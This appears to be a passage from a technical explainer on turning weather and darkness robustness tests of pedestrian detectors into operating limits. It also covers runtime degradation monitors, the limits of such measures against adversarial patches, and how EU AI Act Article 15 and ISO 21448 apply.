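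Here the error is on the safe side, because the simulation predicts failure too early. Simulated darkness with too little noise would predict failure too late, and AegisBench's real night photographs can't show how late.

Real fog is also hard to measure. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, filled a test hall with fog, placed a dummy pedestrian at marked distances, and recorded as visibility rose from about 8 metres to 100 metres. When visibility was about 10 metres, YOLO11 detected the dummy 10 metres away with a confidence of 0.83, and DETR with 0.98. According to the fog formula, only 5% of the dummy's contrast should have remained. The detectors may cope with so little contrast, or the air in front of the camera may have been clearer than the air at the measuring instrument. Fadl and colleagues note that fog drifts in layers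 and recommend using images from at least 30 consecutive seconds.

They also produced rain at measured rates. With the dummy 40 metres away, YOLO11's confidence was 0.51 in rain of 80 millimetres per hour, just above the 0.5 threshold, and it missed the dummy at 100 millimetres per hour. That would put the drop level for this dummy between the two rates. In the fog chamber, Segonne and Duthon found that scores based on two pedestrians varied by about 30%, and that it took about 15 pedestrians to bring the variation below 10%. A drop level based on one dummy could therefore be quite inaccurate.

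Two fogs with the same visibility can also differ in droplet size. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, a chamber experiment from 2019, used droplets with a mean diameter of 2 micrometres in one fog and 6 in another. The test car's high beams were on, so the fog scattered some of their light back into the camera. A drop level measured in daylight fog may not hold at night with headlights on, even at the same visibility.

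A tester can use a small set of real images to correct the simulated severity scale if the set includes measured conditions both milder and harsher than the level where performance is estimated to drop. If simulated fog with 100 metres of visibility and real fog with 90 metres give the same recall, the tester can relabel that simulated level as 90 metres for this detector and camera.

### From a drop level to an operating limit

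An operating limit is a sensor reading beyond which the system changes what it does. Suppose a car has to find pedestrians 40 metres ahead with a recall of 0.95. All the numbers are invented:

1. In simulated fog, recall falls below 0.95 at an optical depth of 1.2, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 1.3. The tester uses 1.1, the cautious end.
2. Visibility is about 3 divided by the attenuation coefficient, so the limit is 3 × 40 / 1.1 = 109 metres.
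3. Real fog images show that the drop comes at a visibility 15% higher than in the simulation. The limit rises to 125 metres.
4. The visibility sensor can read up to 10% too high. A reading of 138 metres could therefore mean a true visibility of 125, so the tester sets the limit at a reading of 140.

The required recall is still an average, so a detector can meet it while missing some pedestrians at low severity. A limit based on a low percentile of the severity at which the detector first misses each pedestrian would better protect them.

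Below the visibility limit, the car could slow down instead of stopping. A pedestrian 20 metres away when visibility is 70 metres is seen through the same optical depth as one 40 metres away when visibility is 140 metres. With a reaction time of one second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 60 kilometres per hour and about 20 metres from 38. Its speed could therefore be limited to 60 kilometres per hour when the visibility reading is 140 metres and 38 when it is 70. This is probably cautious, since a pedestrian at 20 metres also looks twice as tall in the image as one at 40.

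Other systems need different rules. A surveillance camera could report "unable to tell" instead of "no person present", and a drone could fly lower or switch to an infrared camera. The system could wait for a reading of 160 before returning to normal operation, so that it doesn't switch back and forth when the reading hovers around 140.

A limit for darkness is harder to convert to lux. If the unaltered scene has 1,000 lux, a loss of two stops leaves 250 lux. But many cameras respond to dusk with a longer exposure or more amplification, which keeps the image bright and adds blur or noise. A limit in lux therefore applies only to the camera and exposure settings in the test. Calculating it also requires the illuminance of the original scene, which is rarely recorded with ordinary photographs.

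### Can the system tell which level it is in?

A limit is useful only if the system can detect when conditions have crossed it. A fog sensor measures visibility in the right unit, but only near the sensor, and it can't detect a dirty lens. Two methods from 2026 instead estimate the state of the image from the detector's internal features.

#### Distance from clean images

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* adds a small network that converts these features into a vector for each image. During training, software damages two different photographs in the same way, for example with the same blur and compression. The network learns to place their vectors close together and far from those of images with other damage, so the vector depends mainly on the damage rather than on what the photograph shows.

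The reference is the average vector of clean images. A new image's degradation score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the reference, so the score is 0 when the two point in the same direction. The operator sets the warning threshold so that only a chosen share of clean images exceeds it.

The usual measure of such a monitor is AUROC, the probability that a random degraded image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for COCO images with mixed synthetic damage and for real weather from the dataset Seeing Through Fog:

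| Images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Synthetic damage, severity 1 | 88.6% |
| Synthetic damage, severity 5 | 97.1% |
| Real heavy rain | 86.7% |
| Real dense fog | 81.5% |
| Real heavy snow | 71.9% |

The training for the real-weather tests included synthetic weather, which improved the results. Without synthetic weather in training, the AUROC for dense fog was 77.4%. By comparison, the best signal from a detector's own output reached 77.7% at severity 5 of the synthetic damage.

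If the scores of clean and foggy images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 81.5% would mean that a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images catches only about 35% of images in dense fog. The same threshold would catch about 85% of images with synthetic damage at severity 5.

A warning based on the degradation score means only that the image differs from clean images. The detector still handles some degraded images easily, and it can fail on clean ones. To connect the warning to an operating limit, a tester could calculate the degradation score of every shared scene and find the score at which recall falls below the requirement. The tester should do this separately for each condition, because blur and fog with the same score may affect recall differently.

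#### Predicting recall and false alarms

Three of the same researchers, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), estimate performance more directly in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. They ran a fixed YOLOv10 person detector on COCO images with 17 kinds of damage and, for each kind, measured recall, precision and false boxes at every confidence threshold. They then trained a small network to predict these curves from the detector's features for a single image. In operation, the network doesn't need ground-truth boxes or the name of the condition.

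A system can use the predicted curves to choose a new confidence threshold for each image. The table compares this with simpler choices over 18 conditions, including clean images. F1 combines precision and recall, as before:

| Choice of threshold | Average F1 | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen on clean images | 0.641 | 0.148 |
| Fixed, chosen from the average curves over all conditions | 0.654 | 0.285 |
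| Predicted for each image | 0.660 | 0.327 |
| Best for each condition, using the true boxes | 0.662 | 0.324 |

The predicted thresholds came close to the best possible result, but a lower fixed threshold gave about two thirds of the gain without a monitor. Overall recall rose from 0.512 with the threshold chosen on clean images to 0.566, while false boxes more than doubled.

The predicted precision-recall curves matter more for an operating limit than the chosen threshold does, because the system could slow down whenever predicted recall falls below the requirement. Their average error was 0.054, compared with 0.128 for a single average curve applied to every image. But the predictions were worse than the average curve in 4 of the 18 conditions, and in fog, choosing the threshold from the predicted curves slightly lowered F1.

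The predictions also need calibration. When Becker and colleagues used them to keep false boxes below 0.1 per image, the detector exceeded the limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After calibration on labelled validation images, it stayed within the limit in all 18. Becker and colleagues don't expect the calibration to hold in conditions unlike those they tested. Gains on real driving images were small.

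Both methods process one image at a time. Combining successive video frames would reduce random error, but by less than if the errors in each frame were independent.

### Why an operating limit does not bound an attacker

A visibility limit does not protect against an adversarial patch on a clear day. The sensor may measure 5 kilometres of visibility, so the car drives normally even though the patch hides a pedestrian from the detector. The system also cannot apply a limit on patch size in the same way, because it would first have to notice the patch and recognise it as an attack.

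The drop level measured under attack isn't a safe boundary either, because a better search can find a lower one. The measured level can also be too low if the simulation is unrealistic. For example, REAP's patches were more effective when the simulation left out the lighting adjustment.

An attacker can also wait for conditions just inside the limit. In the earlier darkness example, the patch moved the drop from 2.4 stops to 1.5, so a system that relies on its detector up to 2 stops would have a recall of 0.62 instead of 0.80. The operator could lower the limit to 1.5 stops, but this would only protect against the patch used in the test.

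The runtime monitors don't solve this problem. They were trained on image damage such as blur, noise and compression, so there is no reason to assume they would flag an adversarial patch. Even if one did, an attacker who knows the monitor could search for a pattern that hides the pedestrian while keeping the monitor's degradation score low.

### What the rules ask for

#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

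Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It deals with errors and attacks in separate paragraphs:

- Under paragraph 4, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the possible measures.
- Under paragraph 5, systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make the model fail.

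The Act sets no minimum recall, fog level or attack budget. But providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and under Article 13 they must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. An example would be visibility below the level at which recall is still sufficient.

Most detectors aren't automatically high-risk. A detector can be covered because Annex III lists its use, for example as a safety component in managing road traffic. It can also be covered as part of a regulated product that requires outside assessment under the laws in Annex I. In the text adopted in 2024, these products include many medical devices. A camera that only counts customers in a shop would probably not be covered.

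Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a pedestrian detector in an ordinary car, because cars are covered by separate approval laws listed in Section B of Annex I. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules under those laws. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

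#### ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for example when a camera and detector work as designed but miss a pedestrian in fog. The standard calls the detector's weakness a performance insufficiency and the fog that exposes it a triggering condition.

The safety standard ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until there is enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A response curve helps with both tasks because it can reveal a dangerous condition and show roughly the level at which it becomes dangerous. The manufacturer can then improve the detector, add another sensor, restrict the function to better conditions,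 or hand control to the driver.

The standard doesn't prescribe the same recall score or visibility level for every car. The manufacturer has to define and justify acceptance criteria, so the required score used to determine a drop level needs its own justification.

ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. A manufacturer could therefore assess fog under ISO 21448 and adversarial patches under ISO/SAE 21434 without testing a patch in fog.
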